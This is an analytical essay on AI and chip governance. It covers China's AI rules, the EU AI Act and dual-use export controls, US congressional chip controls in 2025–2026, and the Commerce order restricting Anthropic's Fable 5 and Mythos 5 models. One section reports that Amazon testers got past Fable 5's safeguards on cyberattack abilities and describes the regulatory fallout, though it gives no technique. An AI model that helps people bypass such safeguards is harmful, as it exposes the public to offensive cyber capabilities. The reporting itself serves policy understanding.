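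The regulator published a draft of the generative AI rules in April 2023. Seven agencies, including the economic planning agency, issued the final version, which took effect on 15 August. The draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, whereas the final rules asked them to take effective steps to improve the data. They also exempted models that a developer does not offer to the public. The changes suggest that companies and economic officials can soften a Chinese rule even if they can't veto it.

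A national AI statute is taking much longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, but China still had no such law in November 2026, according to the Caixin news report *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster work on AI legislation. The planning agency said on 31 July that it would speed up the AI Law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). In September the minister of state security called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

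On 3 November the planning agency said it plans a basic, comprehensive AI law, along with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. It also wants safety standards and ethical guidelines that cover an AI system's whole life cycle. Caixin's report gives no date for a draft.

The fourth view offers a plausible reason for the delay. A statute has to pass through the national legislature, usually after several readings, while the regulator can already do much of what it wants by issuing rules. But Beijing may also be holding back to avoid burdening its AI companies, and its announcements don't show which reason matters more.

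Fast decisions can also be bad ones. After Beijing called for investment in chips in 2014, cities hurried to start projects, and several in Wuhan, Chengdu and Nanjing ran out of money. Bradford and colleagues blame a system in which local officials hesitate to report bad news to their superiors and no court or legislature can make the leadership reconsider. They also point out that DeepSeek, the most successful Chinese AI company of early 2025, had grown without state funding or close supervision.

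### The European Union

The EU and its national governments share power over exports. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation contains a common list of goods with both civil and military uses that need an export licence, and national governments issue the licences. Each government can also control other goods for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to restrict exports of ASML's machines.

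This arrangement helped the United States, which had to persuade only the Dutch government rather than the whole EU. But companies in other member states that supply parts to ASML lost business because of a decision their governments had not made. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would also have had to defend the Dutch controls if China had challenged them at the World Trade Organization, because it represents all EU members there.

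Bradford and colleagues add that a company could ship controlled goods to another member state and export them from there, since the EU has no internal border controls. This risk is limited because the regulation has, since 2021, let one member state require a licence for goods on another's national list, and because no other European company makes machines like ASML's. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended in 2024 that the EU manage export controls centrally. Fully transferring security powers to the EU would probably require the member states to amend the EU treaties, which would be difficult while parties hostile to the EU are gaining support.

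The EU has far more power over what companies sell in its common market, and it used that power to pass the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, mainly under a treaty article that allows common rules for the market. The proposal treated AI much like other products that can hurt people, with stricter duties for riskier uses. The final Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so member states did not have to give up their powers in those areas to pass it.

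The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, both had to approve the EU's AI Act. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted to add some. In November France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had young AI companies that they hoped would compete with American ones.

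The Council's voting rules weakened the three countries' position. Blocking a law takes at least four governments that represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. The three had about 47 percent but were one government short. They could have looked for a fourth, but negotiators reached a compromise in December that put light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on those that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model. All 27 governments endorsed the deal in February 2024, the Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46, and the Act came into force in August, more than three years after the proposal.

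Institutions explain much of the Act's form, particularly why it is based on market law and doesn't cover defence, but not why it covers general-purpose models. The third view explains that better, because the EU already had a draft when ChatGPT arrived, and the Parliament could add these models to it.

### Counting veto points

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a measure. The table counts the veto points for a licence requirement on chip exports and for a binding national or EU-wide rule that makes developers test their most capable models for dangers. Agencies that answer to the same leader count as one veto point.

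| System | Testing rule for AI models | Licence requirement for chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3: House, Senate, president | 1: the president, acting through BIS |
| European Union | 3: Commission, Parliament, Council | 1 for a national control; 3 for a new EU law |
| China | 1: the party leadership, acting through the regulator | 1: the party leadership, acting through the commerce ministry |

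If each veto holder independently had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, a measure would pass 80 percent of the time with one veto holder and 51 percent of the time with three (0.8³). Real veto holders aren't independent, since an election or a shock can change several minds at once. But the example shows why an American official who could use either route would prefer an export control.

The number of veto points alone also cannot explain why the EU has a testing rule and the United States has no federal one, since both have three veto points for such a rule. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that the number of veto holders matters less than how far apart their preferences are and how each reaches a decision. The US Senate needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can block a bill. In the EU, the Commission has the sole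 right to propose most laws and usually gains influence when they pass, so one of the three veto holders generally favours a proposal from the start.

Actual policy roughly follows this pattern. Graylin and Rosenwasser compared seven areas of AI policy in mid-2026 and classed China's measures as enforced in all seven, the EU's in three and America's in none. They are generous to China, counting the party's "common prosperity" agenda as an enforced measure. They also class American policy on frontier models as "phasing in", although California's law was already in force. A stricter count would probably give the same ranking, but the gaps would be smaller.

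### Reversals under unchanged laws

Institutions change slowly, so they can't alone explain why a government reverses itself within months. No change in legal powers explains why BIS approved H20 sales four months after restricting them, why Commerce partly backed down over Anthropic's models, or why Beijing suspended its October 2025 rare earth controls.

Bradford and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that recent presidents of both parties had "only been ratcheting" trade and investment restrictions "up, not down". The H20 decision broke that pattern within months. They also thought that China had not retaliated significantly, which was true until it restricted rare earths in April. They did call Trump "a major wildcard" and expected corporate lobbying to hold controls back. They forecast a long contest with neither lasting peace nor uncontrolled escalation. That forecast has held up so far,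 but it would fit almost any mix of tightening and relaxation.

A defender can reply that the view explains which decisions are easy to reverse. An office that can adopt a measure alone can usually drop it alone. The American reversals all concerned letters or agency rules, which needed no vote in Congress. By contrast, in March 2025 Trump had to ask Congress to abolish the CHIPS Act, and the EU needs an amending law to delay duties in the AI Act.

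That is a good reply, but it makes the view more modest. Institutions may show that a president can tighten or relax a chip control quickly, but not which he will do or when. Predicting that still requires knowing what China threatened, what Nvidia wanted or what had just alarmed officials. The view would face a harder test if a president had a power he could use quickly but chose to go through Congress, or if Congress repeatedly passed major AI laws faster than agencies issued comparable rules.

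Officials can also stretch their powers. BIS had told companies for years that remote access to software was not an export, then treated remote access to Anthropic's models as one. The EU has used a treaty article on economic emergencies to get around the limits on its powers, although legal scholars doubt that this can replace a treaty change. If officials can find a legal basis whenever they want one badly enough, the written law restricts them less than the fourth view assumes, and their limits depend largely on whether courts are willing to stop them.

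## Can the chip industry still block controls? The defence bills of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Congress dropped a chip control from its annual defence bill. Nvidia had opposed the control. A year later the negotiated text of the next bill contained three chip controls, although Nvidia had again lobbied against such measures. The two years make a useful comparison because the president, the company and the type of bill were the same.

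The defence act is the best-known must-pass bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A president would have to veto the whole bill to block a chip control attached to it.

### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

The GAIN AI Act, led by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer controlled AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It didn't forbid these exports, but it could have prevented them while chips were scarce. If Nvidia could make 100 chips and its American customers wanted 110, none would be left for China. Supporters presented the act as an "America first" measure to appeal to the Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports*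 (2025).

The appeal failed. In September 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to remove the GAIN AI Act from their defence bill. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration feared the act would interfere with its plans to sell large numbers of American chips worldwide and with recent deals on sales to China.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act anyway as part of its defence bill. The House had passed its own bill on 10 September by 231 votes to 196, and Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) records that this version lacked the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. The two chambers then had to agree on one text. Lobbyists have a good opportunity at this stage because negotiators can drop a provision that only one chamber has passed, and nobody has to vote against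 it.

In November White House officials urged members of Congress to reject the act. By 3 December, when Huang was at the Capitol, lawmakers had kept it out of the defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia. On 8 December Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. Under the act, American orders for the chip would have come first.

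The episode supports the industry view less than the headlines suggest. The White House had its own reasons to oppose the act, so it is unclear whether Nvidia would have blocked it alone. The industry was also divided. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) lists Microsoft among the act's supporters, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among its opponents. Microsoft buys AI chips for its data centres and would have gained from priority access to them. If the industry view is right, a control should pass more easily when a powerful company gains from it, but Microsoft's support was not enough to get the act passed.

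### What the three bills of 2026 would do

The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks also leads, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and similarly powerful ones to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028 at the earliest, seven months before Trump's term ends. The defence bill would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports, which the executive now controls alone.

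Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington already licenses for China. The ban would therefore keep Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips there, as it hoped to do, but would leave open the H200 market it had just regained. The GAIN AI Act would have affected the H200 too, so although the 2026 measure sounds harsher, it may have been less costly for Nvidia in this respect.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. A licence requirement controls the first sale, but a buyer in a third country can resell the chips or move them to China. The bill would require companies to track their chips so that they or the government could notice when this happens.

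The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, where American controls depend on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. It would press allies to restrict more sales to China and, as Techkoll reports, to stop servicing machines in Chinese chip factories. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the bill would ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies are still allowed to export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Washington could then restrict the sale of a Dutch machine because it contains American technology, even if the Dutch government wanted to allow the sale.

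China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), and the Japanese toolmakers Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales as well. The Dutch government promised to do everything in its power to stop the MATCH Act. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export restrictions together. The rivalry view predicts that a state will negotiate with allies who share a chokepoint, as the United States did in 2023, but the MATCH Act is closer to an ultimatum.

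### July to October 2026

Members of both parties had introduced the three bills in both chambers over the previous year. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes them as Congress's effort to tighten restrictions while the administration was loosening some of them, notably on the H200. Nvidia's success with the president may therefore have given its opponents in Congress a reason to act. On 14 July, news reports said that the Senate planned to include all three in its defence bill. The Chinese embassy warned that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served nobody's interest.

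The defence bill was in trouble for other reasons. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in mid-July because they opposed the war in Iran. On 22 July the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, almost entirely along party lines (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also planned to attach a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate.

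By late September, Nvidia and its competitor AMD were asking the administration to have the chip provisions removed or softened, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The same strategy had worked in 2025. Their effort suggests that, well before anything was public about Huang and Megaspeed, they thought the provisions had a real chance of passing.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

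American prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips, helped to smuggle them into China. A federal indictment alleges that the company facilitated the diversion of AI technology there. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026)).

In November the public learned that Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied. Huang has acknowledged the relationship, but he testified that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information and did not believe she was an intelligence asset.

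Huang resigned that month but soon returned as chief executive. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Trump phoned him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. On 1 December House members questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Two days later he appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

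Huang told the senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. He thus conceded that chips were getting past the controls, though this does not establish that Nvidia helped the smugglers.

Senators of both parties were hostile. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, argued that spies influence people as well as gather information, and pointed out that Jensen Huang had been lobbying Congress while seeing Alice Huang. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) includes a partial transcript. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wanted to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

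### Senator Scott's consent and the text of 8 December

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to let the three bills into the defence bill on 3 December, the day of the hearing. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. His position shows that when leaders assemble a must-pass bill, the chairman of the committee responsible for a subject can keep a measure out, so counting only the House, the Senate and the president as veto points is incomplete.

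Even then the MATCH Act was in doubt. Gallego said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, arranged to be in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. But on the evening of the 8th, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the act. According to McGuire, the negotiators had softened the act.

On 9 December 2026, the bill was due before the House Rules Committee and still needed final votes in both chambers. The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. Techkoll reported a fear that leaders would link it to a temporary budget, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown. The three bills have got past the stage at which the GAIN AI Act was dropped, but they could still fail.

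### The remote-access rule and the bill

The administration had meanwhile adopted its 19 November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the rule hard to avoid. A data centre that takes on such customers after its chips arrive also needs a licence. American rules often exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but this rule covers foreign servers however small that share is.

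The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS saw a risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. This exemption should help American cloud companies compete with local ones in those countries. Some companies may therefore gain from the details of a control even when their industry appears united against it.

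BIS had been working towards such a measure for some time. It had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and allied governments, leaving companies unsure which older guidance still applied. On 31 May 2026 it stated that companies with a Chinese parent needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they were based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries might have bought Blackwell chips without licences during an 18-month gap in enforcement, although Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap.

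That statement concerned who could buy the chips, but Chinese companies could still rent them. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that a rule against this was nearly ready and could help the department answer its critics. The Megaspeed disclosures may well have affected the release date, but they are a poor explanation for why the rule exists, because officials had been preparing it since before the disclosures.

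The rule controls exports of chips, so it probably doesn't cover a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company, because those chips never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending in Congress in June 2026, would have given BIS power over remote access and might have covered such rentals.

According to McGuire, the 2026 defence bill would order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS could now suspend its own rule on such access in a deal with Beijing, as it suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025, and the bill would make that much harder. The administration may have hoped that Congress would leave the matter alone if BIS acted first, but Congress took it up anyway.

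### What the scandal added

At least four months before the disclosures, the sponsors of the three bills had written them, found allies in both parties and planned to add them to the defence bill, so the scandal did not produce the bills. Scott consented before the public hearing began, so the hearing itself cannot have persuaded him, though the earlier disclosures and the prospect of chairing it could have.

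But the bills' progress by July did not guarantee success. The GAIN AI Act got further in 2025, passing the Senate before negotiators dropped it. The scandal broke as lawmakers were settling the final text, when such measures are most vulnerable. The Business Times concluded that criticism of Huang and Nvidia "propelled lawmakers to back the package", and Shepardson and Freifeld also reported that the measures gained momentum. These are reporters' judgments, but the timing makes them plausible.

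The scandal could have helped the bills by drawing attention to smuggling, which would fit the third view. It could also have helped by discrediting Huang, the most effective lobbyist against them, and so giving senators who might have welcomed his advice in October good reason to avoid it by December. In that case, the controls advanced because the lobby was temporarily weak, which supports the second view that lobbying matters.

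The bill's contents help a little in choosing between these explanations. Smuggling through a Singapore company is a strong argument for tracking chips, but a much weaker one for restricting Dutch lithography machines or licensed sales of Blackwell. If attention to smuggling had been decisive, the Chip Security Act might have advanced alone. All three bills advanced, but the MATCH Act, whose main opponents were foreign toolmakers and their governments, was softened. That fits the idea of a weakened Nvidia slightly better, since the scandal did not discredit ASML. This evidence is thin, because nobody has explained publicly who asked for the changes, and leaders may have treated the three bills as a package from the start.

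### The other differences between the years

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Urged Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act | Supported Huang publicly; Nvidia and AMD asked for its help against the bills |
| Sales to China | Trump approved the H200 after Congress dropped the act | Nvidia already had licences for the H200 |
| Measures | One, giving American buyers priority | Three, covering chips, tracking and equipment |
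| First House vote on the defence bill | 231–196 | 216–212 |
| National elections | None | Midterm elections a month before the final text |
| Changes to the measures | Negotiators dropped the act | Negotiators softened the MATCH Act |

The White House's stance is the strongest alternative explanation to the scandal. In 2025 its officials told Republicans to reject the measure. No comparable campaign against the 2026 text has emerged so far, although the White House may have objected in private. Trump's support for Huang as chief executive does not show what he thought of the bills. If the White House stayed out, that could account for the whole difference between the two years. The scandal might explain why it stayed out, since defending Nvidia's sales had become embarrassing. The H200 licences might also explain it, since they had already given the company much of what it wanted.

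The difficulty of passing the defence bill may also have mattered. Democrats had shown in July that they could block it in the Senate. Their leaders wanted tighter export controls and, Roll Call reported, pressed Trump on the issue in September. Republican leaders who needed Democratic votes had a reason to include something Democrats liked. The election could have worked for or against the controls. A tough line on China is popular with many voters, but the negotiators released their text after the election, when members had less need to please voters.

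Neither rivalry nor legal institutions explains the change well. China's need for American chips did not obviously grow between the two Decembers, and Beijing had been limiting imports. Congress used the same kind of bill under the same rules in both years. Rivalry and legal institutions better explain why members wanted chip controls at all and why they attached them to the defence bill.

### How far two cases can go

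If the 2026 bill becomes law with its chip provisions intact, that will disprove the claim that Nvidia can block any control it dislikes. It could still be true that Nvidia can usually block or soften controls, or that it can block them when the White House helps. Nvidia had that help when it blocked controls in 2025, but perhaps not in 2026.

Two cases can't show which of the seven differences, the six in the table and the scandal, was decisive, and several of them probably affected one another. The Chip Security Act allows a slightly closer comparison, because a bill of that name failed to enter the House's defence bill in 2025 but entered the negotiated text in 2026. Unless its sponsors rewrote it in between, better design can't explain the change, but all the other differences remain.

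Records from the autumn of 2026 could be better evidence of whether the chip industry can still block controls than another year's vote. If a draft from October already contained the three bills and Scott had raised no objection, the scandal added little beyond publicity. If Scott had been refusing consent and changed course in late November, the scandal probably decided the outcome. Messages from the White House to the negotiators would show whether the White House, Nvidia's most important ally, was still helping the company. Only a defeat despite that help would be strong evidence that the industry's power to block controls has declined.

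## Does preparation change what is adopted? The chip rule of 2022 and the model order of 2026

If the third view is right, preparation should affect what a measure contains as well as whether it passes. The October 2022 chip rule and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models are useful to compare because the Commerce Department issued both under the same 2018 Act and sent a letter to a company in each case. Researchers had been publishing proposals on chips for about three years before the rule, whereas the model order came one day after the White House heard about a problem with one of the models.

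### What came before the chip rule

Much of the early work came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre founded at Georgetown University in 2019. That December, Saif Khan's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the equipment China needed to make advanced chips. Khan reasoned that without its own advanced chip factories, China would keep importing chips, and exporting countries could then refuse to sell to particular buyers. Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), another CSET paper, advised against controls on general-purpose AI software and saw more promise in controls on chipmaking equipment.

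The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, made similar recommendations in its final report of March 2021. It wanted the three countries to adopt a presumption of denial for advanced lithography machines bound for China. The aim was to limit China's production of chips at 16 nanometres or below and keep the United States at least two generations ahead. For AI chips, the commission recommended only that sellers report their sales and certify that their customers would not use the chips for human rights abuses.

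In June 2022 CSET's *Silicon Twist*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. On 26 August BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. The letter also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both speed and data transfer, so it already contained a threshold as well as a list of countries.

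| Part of the October 2022 rule | Closest earlier text | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on equipment for factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below | Commission, 2021: limit China's production at 16 nanometres or below | Close, though the commission concentrated on lithography |
| Licences for powerful AI chips sold to anyone in China | Commission, 2021: certificates and sales reports | Same subject, much stricter measure |
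| Threshold for data transfer between chips | BIS's letter to Nvidia, August 2022 | Close, but only six weeks older |
| Licences for Americans who help advanced Chinese factories | Older export rules on helping foreign weapons programmes | Same legal method, new target |
| The United States acts before its allies | CSET, 2019, and commission, 2021: act with Japan and the Netherlands | Opposite |

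The rule matches the proposals best on equipment, which CSET and the commission had studied most. Its harshest parts draw much less on them. The commission's aim was to stay two generations ahead, a goal that Jake Sullivan dismissed as too modest three weeks before the rule. The proposals gave officials a target and a technical limit, but they do not explain why the government went so far beyond them.

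The papers may have mattered less than the people who moved from CSET into government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a member of the commission, joined the Biden White House in 2021, as did CSET researcher Tarun Chhabra. Khan also went to work for the administration. They could have promoted similar controls from inside government without publishing anything first.

No disaster preceded the rule either. In July 2022 analysts discovered that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips, but few people outside the industry noticed. The 2021 change of administration fits Kingdon's theory better, since it put people who had worked on the proposals into office. Even so, they took more than a year and a half to adopt the rule.

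### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 to 12 American companies, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration later approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that trust then broke down after Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organisations to the list. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls when, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the new Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards for the general public.

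Testers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, got round those safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported this to White House officials and then to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter relied on both Commerce's power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence. By about 10 pm Anthropic had withdrawn both models for everyone.

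The government blamed Anthropic for the order. In David Sacks's account on X, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards that kept the public from using Mythos's full cyberattack abilities. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks thought the refusal was inconsistent with the company's lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He wrote that the administration acted "reluctantly" and that its earlier disputes with Anthropic played no part in the decision. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A person familiar with the government's thinking said a pause would have prevented the order.

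Anthropic says officials overreacted to a minor finding and gave the company almost no time to respond. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic pointed out that the government had helped test the safeguards before release and that no tester had found a general way to defeat them. It added that other public models could produce what the testers had obtained. The company doubted that any developer could build safeguards that cannot be bypassed, and warned that the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases.

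Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the response was "way out of line" with its contents. Her view supports Anthropic, though the company chose her as the reviewer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported. He said no interagency review was needed and attributed the technical assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse than what the company saw.

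### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

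Four days later he lifted the licence requirement for both models. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reports that in return Anthropic promised to find and fix weaknesses in its models, work on standards for later ones and tell officials about malicious use. The company had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the testers' method in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had led to the order, though CAISI may still have judged the remaining gap too dangerous for a model this capable.

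Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos did not return to all its earlier users immediately, because Anthropic was still working with the government to arrange access for foreign partners. The export control had ended, but officials kept some influence over who could use Mythos.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported the company's central argument, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful, and the government could send the same kind of letter again. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, warned that other companies building on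 American AI faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

### OpenAI's staged release

Within two weeks of the order, the government restricted another company's model without using export law, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the government's first such request before a release. A source said the government made it because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

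On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected a staggered release, but not a limit this tight or government approval of each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it "the long-term default". CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July.

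A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was legally correct, since President Trump's order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing. But Commerce had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

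### Is using a model remotely an export?

The order to Anthropic depended on the idea that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's computers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the government might be controlling. The government has the clearest case for controlling weights, since whoever holds them has the technology, but that control would affect only the few foreign employees who handle them.

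The government could instead treat a model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, though most answers would not. The letter named the models themselves and no particular kind of answer, so Commerce needed to rely on the broader claim that access to a model is an export.

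For foreigners inside the United States, the claim depends on the word "release" in the deemed-export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The deemed-export rule also does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Fable's users see even less of the program than someone with its object code would.

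Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, a foreign government may not need the weights. That is a good reason to want a control on access, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the existing rules contain one. The order also prohibited even a single question, though copying a model this way takes a huge number.

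The regulations also exempt software that a company has already distributed widely, which might have protected Fable. The government could have used emergency powers instead of the 2018 Act, since it has used them to stop Americans providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

BIS's earlier advice on remote access, cited by Mayer Brown, also counts against Commerce. In January 2026 the House passed the bill that would give BIS power over such access. In its November rule on rented chips, BIS then avoided the question of its power over remote access by controlling the chips' shipment. If Commerce had been confident in its June theory, it could have relied on it then. The critics have the stronger reading of the current rules, although a court might still defer to the government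 on national security.

### What explains the order's breadth

The order covered every use of the models and applied to citizens of allied countries. In practice it covered Americans too, and officials seem to have wanted that. Both sides say officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the product, and used export law when it did not. This fits the fourth view, that officials used a power over foreigners because they had no power to order a recall.

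The limits of that power also explain why the order covered the whole world. An order confined to China would have changed little, because Anthropic already blocked users there. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, notes that users can easily disguise their location and that an American could pass a model's answers to a foreigner. Extending the control to all foreigners dealt with disguised locations but not with Americans passing on answers. The political scientist Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues more generally that export controls assume an item crosses a border, whereas people abroad can use a hosted model without it moving.

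Urgency explains the 90-minute deadline better than it explains the missing exemptions. Officials had known about the launch in advance, and some had wanted controls before it. They had also approved 111 trusted organisations a few weeks earlier, and could have exempted them in one sentence. They may have stopped trusting the list when Anthropic enlarged it, but that would be a reason to remove only the additions.

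It is harder to judge how much personal conflict contributed to the June order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, welcomed the order as proof that breaking with the company had been right. But the restrictions on OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, suggest that officials were also worried about the models. The conflict probably made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances on 12 June, but it doesn't explain why they applied the order to Canadians.

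Commerce had some procedures it could have used, so the lack of a procedure explains less than it first seems to. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and what criteria he would use to lift the control. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a control based on technical parameters in a temporary category called 0Y521, as it had done in January 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. That route requires the agreement of the Defense and State departments, so it is slower than sending a letter.

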